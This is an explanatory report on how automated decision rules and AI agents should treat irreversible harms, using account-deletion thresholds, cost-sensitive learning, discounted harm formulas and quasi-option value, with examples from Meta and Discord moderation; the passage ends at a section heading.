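# Weighting irreversible harms in automated decision rules

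## Decision rules, weights and scrutiny

A decision rule is a procedure that uses the information a system has to choose one of its available actions. Spam filters apply one when they move a message to the junk folder, as does a bank's software when it blocks a card payment. Every such rule produces some mistakes. Some are easy to reverse, as when a user moves a message back to the inbox. Others cause irreversible harm, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state, or that restoring it would take more money or effort than anyone would spend. Designers therefore have to decide whether a rule should treat irreversible outcomes differently from reversible ones and, if so, how.

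Language models have widened the range of systems that face this problem. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can usually see it and discard it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on AI agents, points out that the same error can cause an irreversible change once the model can use tools to act on the world.

Systems that delete accounts they judge fraudulent work at great scale. According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026), the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and acted on 99.9% of them before any user could report them. If one in a thousand of those removals hit a genuine user, 1.1 million people would have lost an account in three months. The harm from a wrongful removal depends on whether the account is restored. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes two families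 whose accounts Meta disabled over accusations that both called baseless. One received a notice that "All your information will be permanently deleted", with no further review. The other got the account back, with an apology, after a local television station took up the case. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about how the company handles bans.

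### Expected value and the threshold for deletion

The usual way to compare actions with uncertain results is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which calls the value of an outcome its "utility", gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The entry then changes the numbers but keeps the outcomes in the same order of preference. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it at home is worth 2 in rain and 8 in sunshine. The expected value of leaving it is now 4.4, so the walker should leave it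 at home.

The rule therefore needs the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. This requirement is hard to meet for irreversible harms. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act on speech, observes that designers can typically describe how bad outcomes are only in words such as "hard to undo". Those words identify an outcome as bad but don't specify how bad it is compared with the alternative.

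Suppose, though, that the company running the account system can put numbers on its mistakes. Let p be the probability that deletion is right, that is, that the account really is fraudulent. Let L be the cost of a wrongful deletion and M the cost of wrongly keeping a fraudulent account. Correct decisions cost nothing. Deleting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Keeping goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Deleting is the cheaper action when

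(1 − p)L < pM

Adding pL to both sides gives L < p(L + M), and dividing by L + M gives

p > L / (L + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. With L = 9 and M = 1 it is 0.90, so the system deletes only accounts whose estimated probability of fraud is above 90%. Now suppose that support staff can restore a deleted account in full. The user loses a few days' access and the staff lose some time, so L falls to 1.5 and the threshold to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. The rule is the same in both cases, and only L has changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which deals with agents whose instructions change while they work, treats undoing in a similar way. Where an exact inverse exists, the loss from a mistaken action is the time and effort needed to carry out the inverse, which is typically small.

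The formula is a standard result in cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) derive it as the cost of a false positive (here, deleting a genuine account) divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. They note that ordinary classifiers use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors cost the same. They also show that correct decisions can be given a cost of zero without loss of generality, because the choice depends only on the difference in cost between deleting a genuine account and keeping it, which is L.

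As a result, the best action may not match the more likely state of affairs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The account system with L = 9 does the reverse and leaves open an account that is 85% likely to be fraudulent. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) presents the same idea as a principle, without giving a number. It holds that a decision-maker should inflict significant harm only when certainty is high enough, and should otherwise err towards less harm.

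The same threshold arose in medicine from the question of when a doctor should treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is again 0.90. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a version for question answering, in which a model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

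A decision threshold also implies a ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease, which implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a company that deletes accounts only when the estimated probability of fraud is above 95% implicitly treats a wrongful deletion as 19 times worse than a missed fraud. The ratio and the threshold are easy to confuse. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, treats one error as 5 times as bad as the other and gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5. The formula gives 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6.

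All of this depends on p being accurate. The scikit-learn example assumes a calibrated model, meaning that about 90% of the accounts it rates at 0.9 are fraudulent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which scores models by a threshold rule of this type, cautions that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true probability of success. The damage from overconfidence grows with L. If the system reports 0.92 for accounts that are fraudulent only 80% of the time, it deletes them at an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 each, compared with 0.8 for keeping them.

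The threshold approaches 1 as a wrong action becomes more harmful, so it can also be hard to reach without overstating confidence. In the speech case, an agent must be right that someone was addressing it, about who was speaking and about what the person said. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* calculates that an agent 95% sure of each is only about 86% sure overall. For the account system, 86% would be enough to delete an account only if staff could restore it.

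### Two ways to treat irreversible outcomes differently

The change from 0.60 to 0.90 came from an honest estimate of the harm each deletion causes. A designer who wants the rule to guard further against irreversible outcomes has two other options.

A weight is a factor by which the rule multiplies the cost of an outcome when it compares actions. With a weight w on wrongful deletion, the threshold becomes wL/(wL + M). If L = 9 and M = 1, a weight of 2 raises the threshold from 0.90 to 18/19, or about 0.947. At the threshold, the company then accepts one wrongful deletion in 19 deletions instead of one in ten.

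Weights of this kind already exist in related fields. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply a treatment's harm by a factor for how heavily the patient weighs that harm against the consequences of the disease. The factor is 1 for a patient who weighs them equally. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) includes a similar factor, called "harm aversion", in the quantity that an agent maximises, so that harm counts for more than an equal amount of benefit.

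A weight is a further claim, beyond the estimate of L, and needs its own justification. If an L of 9 already covers everything the user permanently loses, a weight of 2 makes the rule behave as though the user lost twice that. Designers can also introduce a weight by accident. Elkan warns that they easily measure different costs from different starting points. Someone who enters a user's lost photographs as a cost of deleting the account, and again as a benefit of keeping it, has counted them twice. If the photographs make up all of L, the effect is exactly a weight of 2.

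The other means is scrutiny before acting, such as gathering evidence, running a second check or referring the case to a human. Scrutiny improves the estimate of p that the system compares with the threshold. It does not change the harm assigned to the outcome, so it does not move the threshold as a weight does.

The difference shows in a batch of 100 accounts, each with a 92% probability of being fraudulent. On average, 92 are fraudulent and 8 are genuine. Suppose that a check costs 0.25 per account and always correctly shows whether the account is fraudulent.

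| Action on all 100 accounts | Expected cost if deletion is permanent (L = 9) | Expected cost if staff can restore accounts (L = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 8 × 9 = 72 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 |
| Keep | 92 × 1 = 92 | 92 × 1 = 92 |
| Check, then delete or keep | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 |

If deletion is permanent and no check is available, the unweighted rule deletes all 100 accounts, because deleting them costs 72 and keeping them costs 92. A weight of 2 raises the cost of deletion to 144, so the rule keeps all 100, leaving 92 fraudulent accounts open to spare 8 genuine users. Checking costs 25, spares the same 8 users and removes the fraudulent accounts. If staff can restore accounts, immediate deletion costs only 12, so checking is not worthwhile. In this example, the costs justify checking permanent deletions even without a weight. However, the example overstates the benefit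 of checking, since real reviewers make mistakes. A check that cost more than 0.72 per account would also be worse than deleting at once, even when deletion is permanent.

Some recent designs for AI agents apply more scrutiny to irreversible actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a repair robot whose planner permits a reversible step unless it knows that a precondition is false, but permits an irreversible step only after verifying every precondition. The rules differ because the robot loses only a few seconds if it reaches for a spare part and finds the slot empty, but permanently destroys hardware if it pulls a module from a unit that still has power.

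*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, sorts actions by reversibility. An action's class determines which execution modes the agent can use, "rather than scaling" the estimated cost. For instance, an approval step is available for irreversible actions and for those that the agent can only compensate for. Reversibility can still affect the cost estimate, which includes a size factor that covers, among other things, the cost of rolling an action back. However, including that cost is closer to estimating L accurately than to applying a weight to it.

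A 2026 case shows how the harm from a decision rule can depend on the system that carries it out. Discord, a messaging platform, matches uploaded images against known harmful material. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a match should pause the user's uploads while a member of staff reviews the image. The pause is reversible, and the review comes before any heavier penalty. A bug instead banned about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and 200 more over one weekend, for images as harmless as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), the bug also stopped the system from automatically restoring cleared accounts. Discord says it has since lifted all the bans, but Windows Central mentions a note by users on the company's post that disputes this. By preventing automatic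 restoration, the bug in effect raised L, while the matching system kept flagging images as if a false match would still lead only to a short pause.

### The reasons on offer

People who want irreversible outcomes to get more weight or more checking usually give one of four reasons. The first is duration. An irreversible harm goes on hurting the person for longer, and *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) gives such harms more ethical weight because of their lasting impact. The second is learning, since a system that postpones an irreversible act may find out something that changes the decision. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, and *Metis AI* (2026) traces it to 1974 work by the economists Arrow and Fisher. The third is loss aversion. People tend to count a loss for more than a gain of the same size, and a system that acts for them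 might do the same. The fourth is risk aversion, a preference for a safer option over a riskier one with a higher expected value. In Bernoulli's 1738 example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pauper sensibly declines to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

Writers often fail to distinguish these reasons. The harm taxonomy, for example, objects to irreversible harms both because they last and because they limit future options, but a harm can last forever even when nobody would have learned anything by waiting. The reasons may also call for different responses. An automated system could give irreversible outcomes more weight than reversible ones, give them more scrutiny, or do neither once it has estimated the costs properly. Which of these should it do, and which of the four reasons supports each response?

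## What makes a harm irreversible

In the account example, the threshold for deletion was 0.60 when staff could fully restore a deleted account and 0.90 when they could not. Real systems often fall between these two cases. A company may restore the login but not the messages, or restore both after a month in which the user lost customers. To apply the earlier definition of irreversible harm, a designer has to know which features of the state before the harm matter, and whose ability and willingness to restore them count.

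### The objection that every act is irreversible

In one sense, every act is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and loses those working hours forever. Even where divorce is easy, the paper adds, a marriage is irreversible in the sense that the couple were married for the period in question. Under this definition, a rule that gives irreversible acts special treatment would have to give it to every act.

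According to Sunstein, whether a harm is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes the act. Support staff can reverse the harm of a user having no account by restoring the account, but nobody can change the fact that the user had no account on 3 May. Pols and Romijn (2013) argue in *Irreversible Social Change* that any useful definition must avoid classing every change as irreversible because time passes, or every change as reversible because someone with unlimited time and resources could undo it.

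In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. The objection about time is closest to the thermodynamic sense, which concerns physical processes that do not run backwards by themselves, such as burning fuel. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that the patient will not regain the lost function. In the economic sense, an investment is irreversible to the extent that the investor cannot recover the money. Sunstein notes that even buying office equipment is not fully reversible, because it usually resells for much less than it cost. A decision rule compares outcomes by what people lose, so the medical and economic senses fit it better.

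Deciding whether a harm is irreversible involves value judgements, because someone must choose which features of the earlier state count. A company that checks only whether the user can log in will record an account as restored, but a user who lost ten years of messages will disagree. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they reviewed the environmental literature in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*. Scientists in that field use "irreversible" either for a change that is final or for one that cannot be reversed within a chosen scale of time or space, and the word can carry a value judgement. The choice of time scale also matters for automated decisions. A six-week ban is a nuisance to a casual user, but it may force a shop that takes all its orders through the account to close.

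A harm can be irreversible without being serious. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not require special precautions.

### What stands in the way of restoration

Some harms are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can revive a dead person or recover a file once new data has overwritten the only copy.

More often, restoration is possible but expensive. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, since even lost forests can come back at a price. The definition requires that restoration cost more than anyone would spend, so whether a harm is irreversible depends on who is paying. Suppose that an engineer needs a day, at a cost of $500, to rebuild a deleted account from archived data. A user who kept a customer list in the account might gladly pay that. The company, which would bear the cost but suffers none of the loss, might refuse, and if it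 doesn't let users pay either, the loss is permanent. An accurate estimate of L, the cost of a wrongful deletion, therefore has to account for whether the company will allow the account to be restored, as well as whether its engineers could restore it.

The person who suffers a harm sometimes has no authority to reverse it, and Pols and Romijn account for this by defining irreversibility relative to a party. A change is irreversible for someone if its effects will probably last for that person's lifetime or longer, the person cannot obtain the means to undo them, and the change destroys something that the person has reason to regard as having no substitute. (They make a parallel provision for changes that create something, such as nuclear waste.) A new law may be irreversible for a citizen but not for the government that can repeal it. When Tanzania's government granted 99-year land leases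 to foreign investors, the change was irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land, but not necessarily for the country. A user with a disabled account is in much the same position as the smallholders. So is an AI agent that has permission to delete records but not to restore them, although its operator may be able to restore them in minutes if someone reports the mistake.

Pols and Romijn define irreversible harm more narrowly than this report does. Someone who loses $500 to a fraudster will probably never recover it, but other money is a perfect substitute, so the loss would not be irreversible under their definition. This difference in labels doesn't matter for a decision rule as long as L reflects the modest size of the loss.

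Other people's reactions also make a harm harder to reverse. A newspaper can correct a false report about a company, but the correction does not cancel the trades of investors who sold their shares that morning.

### Five hard cases

Deleting a file is reversible if it has a recent, working backup, though anything the user wrote since that backup is lost. The delete command is the same whether or not a backup exists, so a system cannot determine from the command alone how much harm the deletion could do.

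The harm from a sent message is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible because it depends on what the message says and when any correction is read. If an assistant sends the wrong time for a meeting, a correction an hour later usually repairs the mistake, unless the recipient has already set out. If it sends a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer, a second message can't make the employer forget it.

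Refunding a mistaken payment restores the payer's balance, because money is interchangeable, but it does not undo the effects of being without the money in the meantime. If the payment left the payer unable to cover rent, the refund does not remove the late fee or the landlord's distrust. The payer may also be unable to compel a refund, in which case reversal depends on the recipient.

Releasing someone from wrongful detention does not return the days they spent in custody, and it may not restore a lost job. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* notes that stigma can persist even after vindication. According to the same paper, rights-based ethics treats a violation as wrong whether or not anyone later remedies it.

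Death is irreversible under any definition a decision rule could use. The person who died also cannot be compensated, although payments to relatives may make up for some of what the relatives lost.

### Classes of agent actions

*Revisable by Design* proposes a classification for AI agents that use software tools. It has four classes:

- Idempotent actions, in the paper's usage, leave the outside world unchanged. Reading a file is an example. (In ordinary computing usage, the term covers any action that has the same effect when repeated.)
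- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can delete again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one with a prohibitive cost. The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

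The paper uses these classes to work out what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, an idempotent action causes no loss and a reversible one usually causes little. A compensable action causes a loss that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has taken it. After an irreversible action, such as sending an email, even an agent with a better planner cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. Designers can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

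The paper derives a *reversibility ratio* from the classes, which is the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If six of an agent's eight tools read or write recoverable files, one sends emails and one makes payments, the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75. The paper infers that in a run of n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ratio) × n, or 3 for 12 actions. This follows only if the agent uses the email and payment tools at least as often as their share of the toolset. An agent that reads eleven files and sends one email has taken only one action with unavoidable costs. The ratio also counts a tool that sends reminders the same as one that erases a database. It can help a designer compare toolsets, but it does not give a value for L.

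The experiments used simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and introduced revisions that contradicted compensable actions the agent had already taken. One method returned to just before the earliest conflict, compensated for actions where necessary, and planned again from there. In the main set of 1,008 runs, a language model judge gave this method an average of 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for a full restart, which undid everything and began again. The difference was not statistically significant. Agents that ignored the revision scored 1.99. The method discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, against 11.41 for a full restart, but used more tokens (136,800 against 116,600). These results support keeping work that is still valid. They are weaker evidence about the harm real mistakes cause, because the tools were simulated and no real person had read the emails.

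A harm's class also depends on the circumstances, so a single label for each tool is not enough. Sending an email with the wrong meeting time causes a compensable harm, but sending one that discloses a diagnosis causes an irreversible harm. A rule that compares the size of harms needs a number for each case.

### A formula for degrees of reversibility

Suppose a harm causes a loss of h in every period it lasts. At the end of each period, someone repairs it with probability r. A loss one period ahead counts γ (gamma) times as much as the same loss now, with γ slightly below 1.

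The first period costs h for certain. The harm survives into the second period with probability 1 − r, and losses there are discounted by γ, so the expected cost of that period is hγ(1 − r). For the third period it is hγ²(1 − r)², and so on. Each term is γ(1 − r) times the one before, so the total is

h / (1 − γ(1 − r))

With h = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of repair per period (r) | Average number of periods the harm lasts | Total expected cost |
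|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss from a permanent harm is about 50 times the loss from one with an even chance of repair in each period. The formula also gives the two values of L used earlier in the account example. If a wrongly deleted account causes its user a loss of 0.09 per period, permanent deletion causes a total loss of 0.09 × 100 = 9. With a 5% chance of restoration per period, the total falls to about 1.5.

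The objection about time is partly right, as the last row of the table shows. Even when repair is certain after one period, the harm during that period is a permanent loss of 1. Every harm causes some permanent loss of this kind, but it can be a hundredth of the loss from a harm that never ends.

In the formula, repair only stops a harm from continuing, so a wrongful detention needs a separate term for lasting effects such as job loss. If detention causes 1 unit of harm per period and the chance of release each period is 0.5, the formula gives an expected total harm of 1.98. If losing a job causes a further 0.2 units per period, and the chance of finding equivalent work is 5% per period, the job loss adds about 3.4, more than the detention itself.

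The formula assumes that r stays constant, but the chance of repair often disappears at a deadline. If a company can restore an account only within five periods, with a chance of 0.5 in each, and then erases the data, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it won't restore the account in time. That small chance of permanent harm raises the expected loss from 1.98 to about 4.9. The formula also adds up losses forever, which is too long for harms that end when the victim dies. A designer can lower γ to account for the chance that the victim has died.

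### The double-counting argument

Sunstein considers the view that irreversibility is simply an aspect of how serious a harm is. On that view, he says, a precautionary principle for irreversible harm is important but "not especially distinctive". Applied to decision rules, the same thought gives an argument against putting a weight on irreversible outcomes:

1. The rule counts losses in every future period.
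2. It uses an accurate chance of repair.
3. A single scale can express everything that people lose.
4. Permanence makes a harm worse only by making it last longer.
5. The estimated cost therefore includes permanence already, and a further weight for permanence counts it twice.

A designer using the harm taxonomy could easily count permanence twice. The taxonomy treats irreversibility and duration as separate attributes of a harm, and under it the ethical score rises sharply when both are present. It ranks environmental harm as the most irreversible category and also rates it as long-term, so multiplying the two ratings would penalise the extinction of a species twice for being permanent.

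In practice each premise can fail, though the failures don't all support a weight.

A rule that counts losses over only ten periods gives a permanent harm a value of about 9.6 instead of the correct 100, but its value for a harm with r = 0.5 is almost exactly right. Too steep a discount has a similar effect. If the designer sets γ to 0.9 when it should be 0.99, the calculated loss from a permanent harm falls from 100 to 10, while the loss from the quickly repaired harm falls only from 1.98 to 1.82. A rule can also stop counting too soon if it covers only the account holder's lifetime. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, argues that people have reasons to care about preserving some goods beyond their own lives. For example, a family may want a dead parent's photographs for decades.

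A weight could correct for the ten-period limit, but it would have to vary with the harm. The right weight is about 10.5 for a permanent harm, 5.5 for a harm with a 1% chance of repair per period, and 1 if that chance is 50%. A designer who knows enough to choose these weights could usually count the later periods directly. A weight makes more sense when the rule is part of a product whose time horizon the buyer cannot change.

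Errors in estimating r, the chance that a harm is reversed in a given period, distort the estimated cost most when the harm is nearly permanent. Using 0.01 when the true value is 0 halves the estimated cost, while using 0.51 when the true value is 0.50 changes it by about 2%. Averaging r across uncertain cases can make the error larger. Suppose a system does not know whether a deleted account has a working backup, and the two possibilities are equally likely. With a backup, r is 0.5 in every period, and without one it is 0. A system that uses the average r, 0.25, estimates the cost at 3.9. The correct expected cost is the average of the costs in the two cases, 1.98 and 100, which is about 51, or 13 times as much.

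A weight on irreversible outcomes would not correct this mistake, because a system that estimates r at 0.25 will class the deletion as reversible and not apply the weight. The system should instead average the two costs or check whether the backup works. Checking the backup is a form of scrutiny, but it examines the chance of repair in this case, not whether the account is fraudulent. Discord's moderation bug, which disabled the automatic restoration of cleared accounts, shows why this check can be worthwhile.

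Sunstein identifies two things people may have in mind when they stress irreversibility. One is the value of keeping options open while information is missing, which needs its own calculation. The other is that some losses differ in kind from a loss of money, which is a deeper objection to the premise of a single scale. People do not regard a species, a friendship or a child as interchangeable with a sum of money, and compensation does not restore what they lost. Pols and Romijn draw a similar line between compensation and substitution, using another author's example that a loaf of bread may compensate someone for a lost glass of water without being a substitute for it. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the discussion to public health and medical practice. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that when something can be done about a loss, outsiders may never know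 whether it is enough.

This last difficulty applies directly to an automated system, which estimates other people's losses from outside. If a company sets L at its usual compensation payment and the payment does not make up for the loss, L is too low and needs a better estimate. If the loss cannot be placed on the scale at all, a weight does not help, because the rule has no number to multiply. A designer who takes this view has more reason to refer such cases to a human or to forbid the action. Sunstein does not think that these losses are infinitely bad. People give up only a limited amount to visit a beach or protect a child, and he says that this conception of irreversibility does not point to any particular approach. He also warns that losses of this kind may lie on both sides of a decision, as they would if a wrongly retained account let a fraudster contact a child.

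The fourth premise, that permanence matters only through duration, leaves out part of what a person loses when they can't appeal. An appeal raises the chance of repair, and a good estimate of r includes that effect, but a person may also value being heard even if the decision stands. The Maryland family whose notice from Meta ruled out further review had a grievance about that as well as about the lost account.

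Appeals also help the operator find its mistakes. In the earlier example of an overconfident system, deleting an account caused a loss that was, on average, 1 greater than the loss from keeping it. Successful appeals could reveal that error. If users cannot appeal, and the system deletes another 10,000 such accounts before anyone notices, the extra loss is 10,000. Most of it falls on later users, so an L based on the first user's loss leaves it out.

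Pols and Romijn observe that irreversible harms often reduce people's capacity to resist or recover from later ones. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit may no longer be able to afford a lawyer for the next dispute. If that lowers the chance of repairing the next harm from 0.5 to 0.05 per period, that harm's weight rises from about 2 to about 17.

Duration alone does not capture these drawbacks of permanence, but a weight on L is a poor way to represent them. The weight would add a great deal for an account full of family photographs and almost nothing for an empty one, even though an appeal from the owner of the empty account might reveal just as much about the system's errors.

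## The value of waiting to learn

When the owner of an empty account appeals, the company learns of an error only after the system has acted. If the act was irreversible, this information cannot help that owner. If the system had waited, it could have used the same information to make a better choice. An irreversible act therefore has a disadvantage separate from how long the harm lasts, because it makes later information useless for that decision.

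Economists first calculated the value of waiting to learn for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher did so in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. A common example is a government that could build a dam in a scenic canyon. The government has a good idea of what the dam would be worth, but research may show that the canyon contains a valuable species. If it preserves the canyon for now, it can decide whether to build after seeing the research, an option it loses by building now. An analysis that compares only the expected values of building and preserving leaves out the value of this option, so it favors building too often.

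The prospect of learning more later tends to favour the option that can still be changed. This *irreversibility effect* does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive it for a decision-maker who maximises expected benefits.

### A model with two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the argument in a two-period model. In the first period, the decision-maker either acts or preserves. Acting settles the outcome for both periods, while preserving lets the decision-maker choose again in the second period, once the facts are clear.

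Acting now has the same expected value, A, however sophisticated the decision-maker is, because it leaves nothing more to decide. The value of preserving now depends on what the decision-maker expects to happen next:

- Vₙ is its value to someone who thinks the choice is now or never, so that preserving now means preserving for good.
- Vₚ is its value to someone who knows that acting later is possible but expects to learn nothing. This person calculates the expected value of each later action and takes the larger.
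- Vₗ is its value to someone who expects to learn the facts before choosing. This person takes the better action in each possible case and then averages the results.

Traeger uses these values to define three quantities. The net present value (NPV) of acting is A − Vₙ, the comparison a conventional analysis makes. The simple option value (SOV) is Vₚ − Vₙ, the value of being able to act later even without learning anything. The quasi-option value (QOV) is Vₗ − Vₚ, the value of learning to someone who has postponed the act.

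Neither option value can be negative. Having the option to act later cannot hurt, because nobody has to use it. Learning cannot hurt either, because choosing the best action in each case gives an average payoff at least as high as choosing one action for all cases. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves this with Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages.

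Waiting is better than acting now when Vₗ > A. Subtracting Vₙ from both sides turns this into QOV + SOV > NPV. The decision-maker should therefore act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. Delay multiplies its costs and returns by a discount factor β. Waiting without learning is then worth β (the simple option value), and learning adds 0.5β (the quasi-option value). Waiting is better than investing at once only if the sum, 1.5β, exceeds 1, which requires β to be above two-thirds. If β is 0.6, learning adds 0.3, but investing at once is still better because waiting is worth only 0.9 in total.

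### The model applied to a deletion

Suppose an automated system manages storage for a small firm and finds a folder of old project files. Deleting it now would save $100 in fees. A former client will decide next month whether to renew a contract, and the probability of renewal is 0.4. If the client renews, the files will be worth $200. Otherwise they will be worth nothing. If the system waits for the decision and then deletes the folder, it saves only $90, because the firm will have paid another month's fee.

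| Plan | Client renews (0.4) | Client does not renew (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep for good | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Delete next month, whatever happens | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Wait for the news, then choose | 200 | 90 | 134 |

A system that considers only the first two plans deletes the folder, because $100 is more than $80. The net present value of deletion is $20. The simple option value is $90 − $80 = $10, and the quasi-option value is $134 − $90 = $44. Their sum, $54, is more than $20, so the system should wait. Waiting is worth $34 more than deleting now.

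If the system can wait, it should also require a higher probability that the files are worthless before deleting them. Let p be the probability that the client renews. If the system must decide now, it should delete the files whenever 200p is below 100, which means whenever the probability that they are worthless is above 50%. If it can wait, waiting is worth 200p + 90(1 − p), or 90 + 110p. This is below 100 only if p is less than 1/11, so the system should delete the files at once only if the probability that they are worthless is above about 91%.

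A weight on the loss of the files could also stop the immediate deletion. With a weight of 1.5, the rule counts the expected value of keeping them as 120 instead of 80, so the system keeps them. If it applies the rule again after the client decides, it obtains the full 134. But the same weight would also make the system keep the files when no news was coming, for an expected value of 80 instead of 100. To avoid this, the weight would have to depend on what the system could learn and when. Including waiting among the available actions is simpler.

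Once a system does that, it doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value separately. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point by quoting an environmental economics textbook. The textbook describes quasi-option value as a benefit of a better decision procedure, which an analyst should not add to the value of the thing preserved. In the example, the 134 already includes the benefit of learning, so adding another 44 would count that benefit twice, much as a weight can count permanence twice.

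### Other quantities called option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that most investments are largely irreversible but that firms can delay them to wait for information about prices and costs. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the highest expected value when the decision-maker can act now or wait and learn, minus the highest expected value when the choice is now or never. For the folder, this is 134 − 100 = 34.

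The Dixit-Pindyck value differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher argues that they are equivalent. Traeger credits a 2005 note by Mensink and Requate with showing the difference. In the folder example, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 34 and quasi-option value is 44. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the system has decided to wait, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the whole gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment. When acting now is worthwhile but waiting is better still, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals QOV + SOV − NPV, here 44 + 10 − 20. It gives a simpler test, because a positive value always means that the decision-maker should wait. Traeger's quantities give more detail about why, because they divide the total of 54 into 44 from learning and 10 from being able to delete later.

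Economists use these terms inconsistently. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for how much waiting gains over the better of two alternatives, acting now or preserving for good. For the folder, that would be 34. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper separates quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information, which is also 34 here. A firm that would otherwise delete the folder today gains only 34 from being able to learn. Environmental economists have also used "option value" for an adjustment that depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. An argument for waiting based on that adjustment relies on people's attitudes to risk, not on what they might learn.

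### When the deletion can be undone

Now let the storage company recover a deleted folder for a fee of k dollars. Recovery also brings back the storage fees, so the firm loses the $100 it had saved. The system can then delete the folder today and recover it if the client renews. This plan is worth 200 − k if the client renews and 100 otherwise, giving an expected value of

0.4(200 − k) + 0.6 × 100 = 140 − 0.4k

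Waiting is worth $134, so deleting first is better when the recovery cost, k, is below $15. If recovery is free, deleting first is better by $6, because the firm avoids a $10 monthly fee in the 60% of cases where the files turn out to be worthless. If recovery costs $50, deleting first is worth $120, so the system should wait.

If the recovery fee k is above $100, recovery costs more than it gains, so the firm would never pay for it and the deletion is irreversible in this report's sense. But the system should already wait when the fee is $15. A rule that applied caution only to irreversible deletions would therefore act too soon whenever the fee was between $15 and $100.

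### Uncertainty, learning and affordable delay

The argument for waiting rests on three premises, and each can fail in practice.

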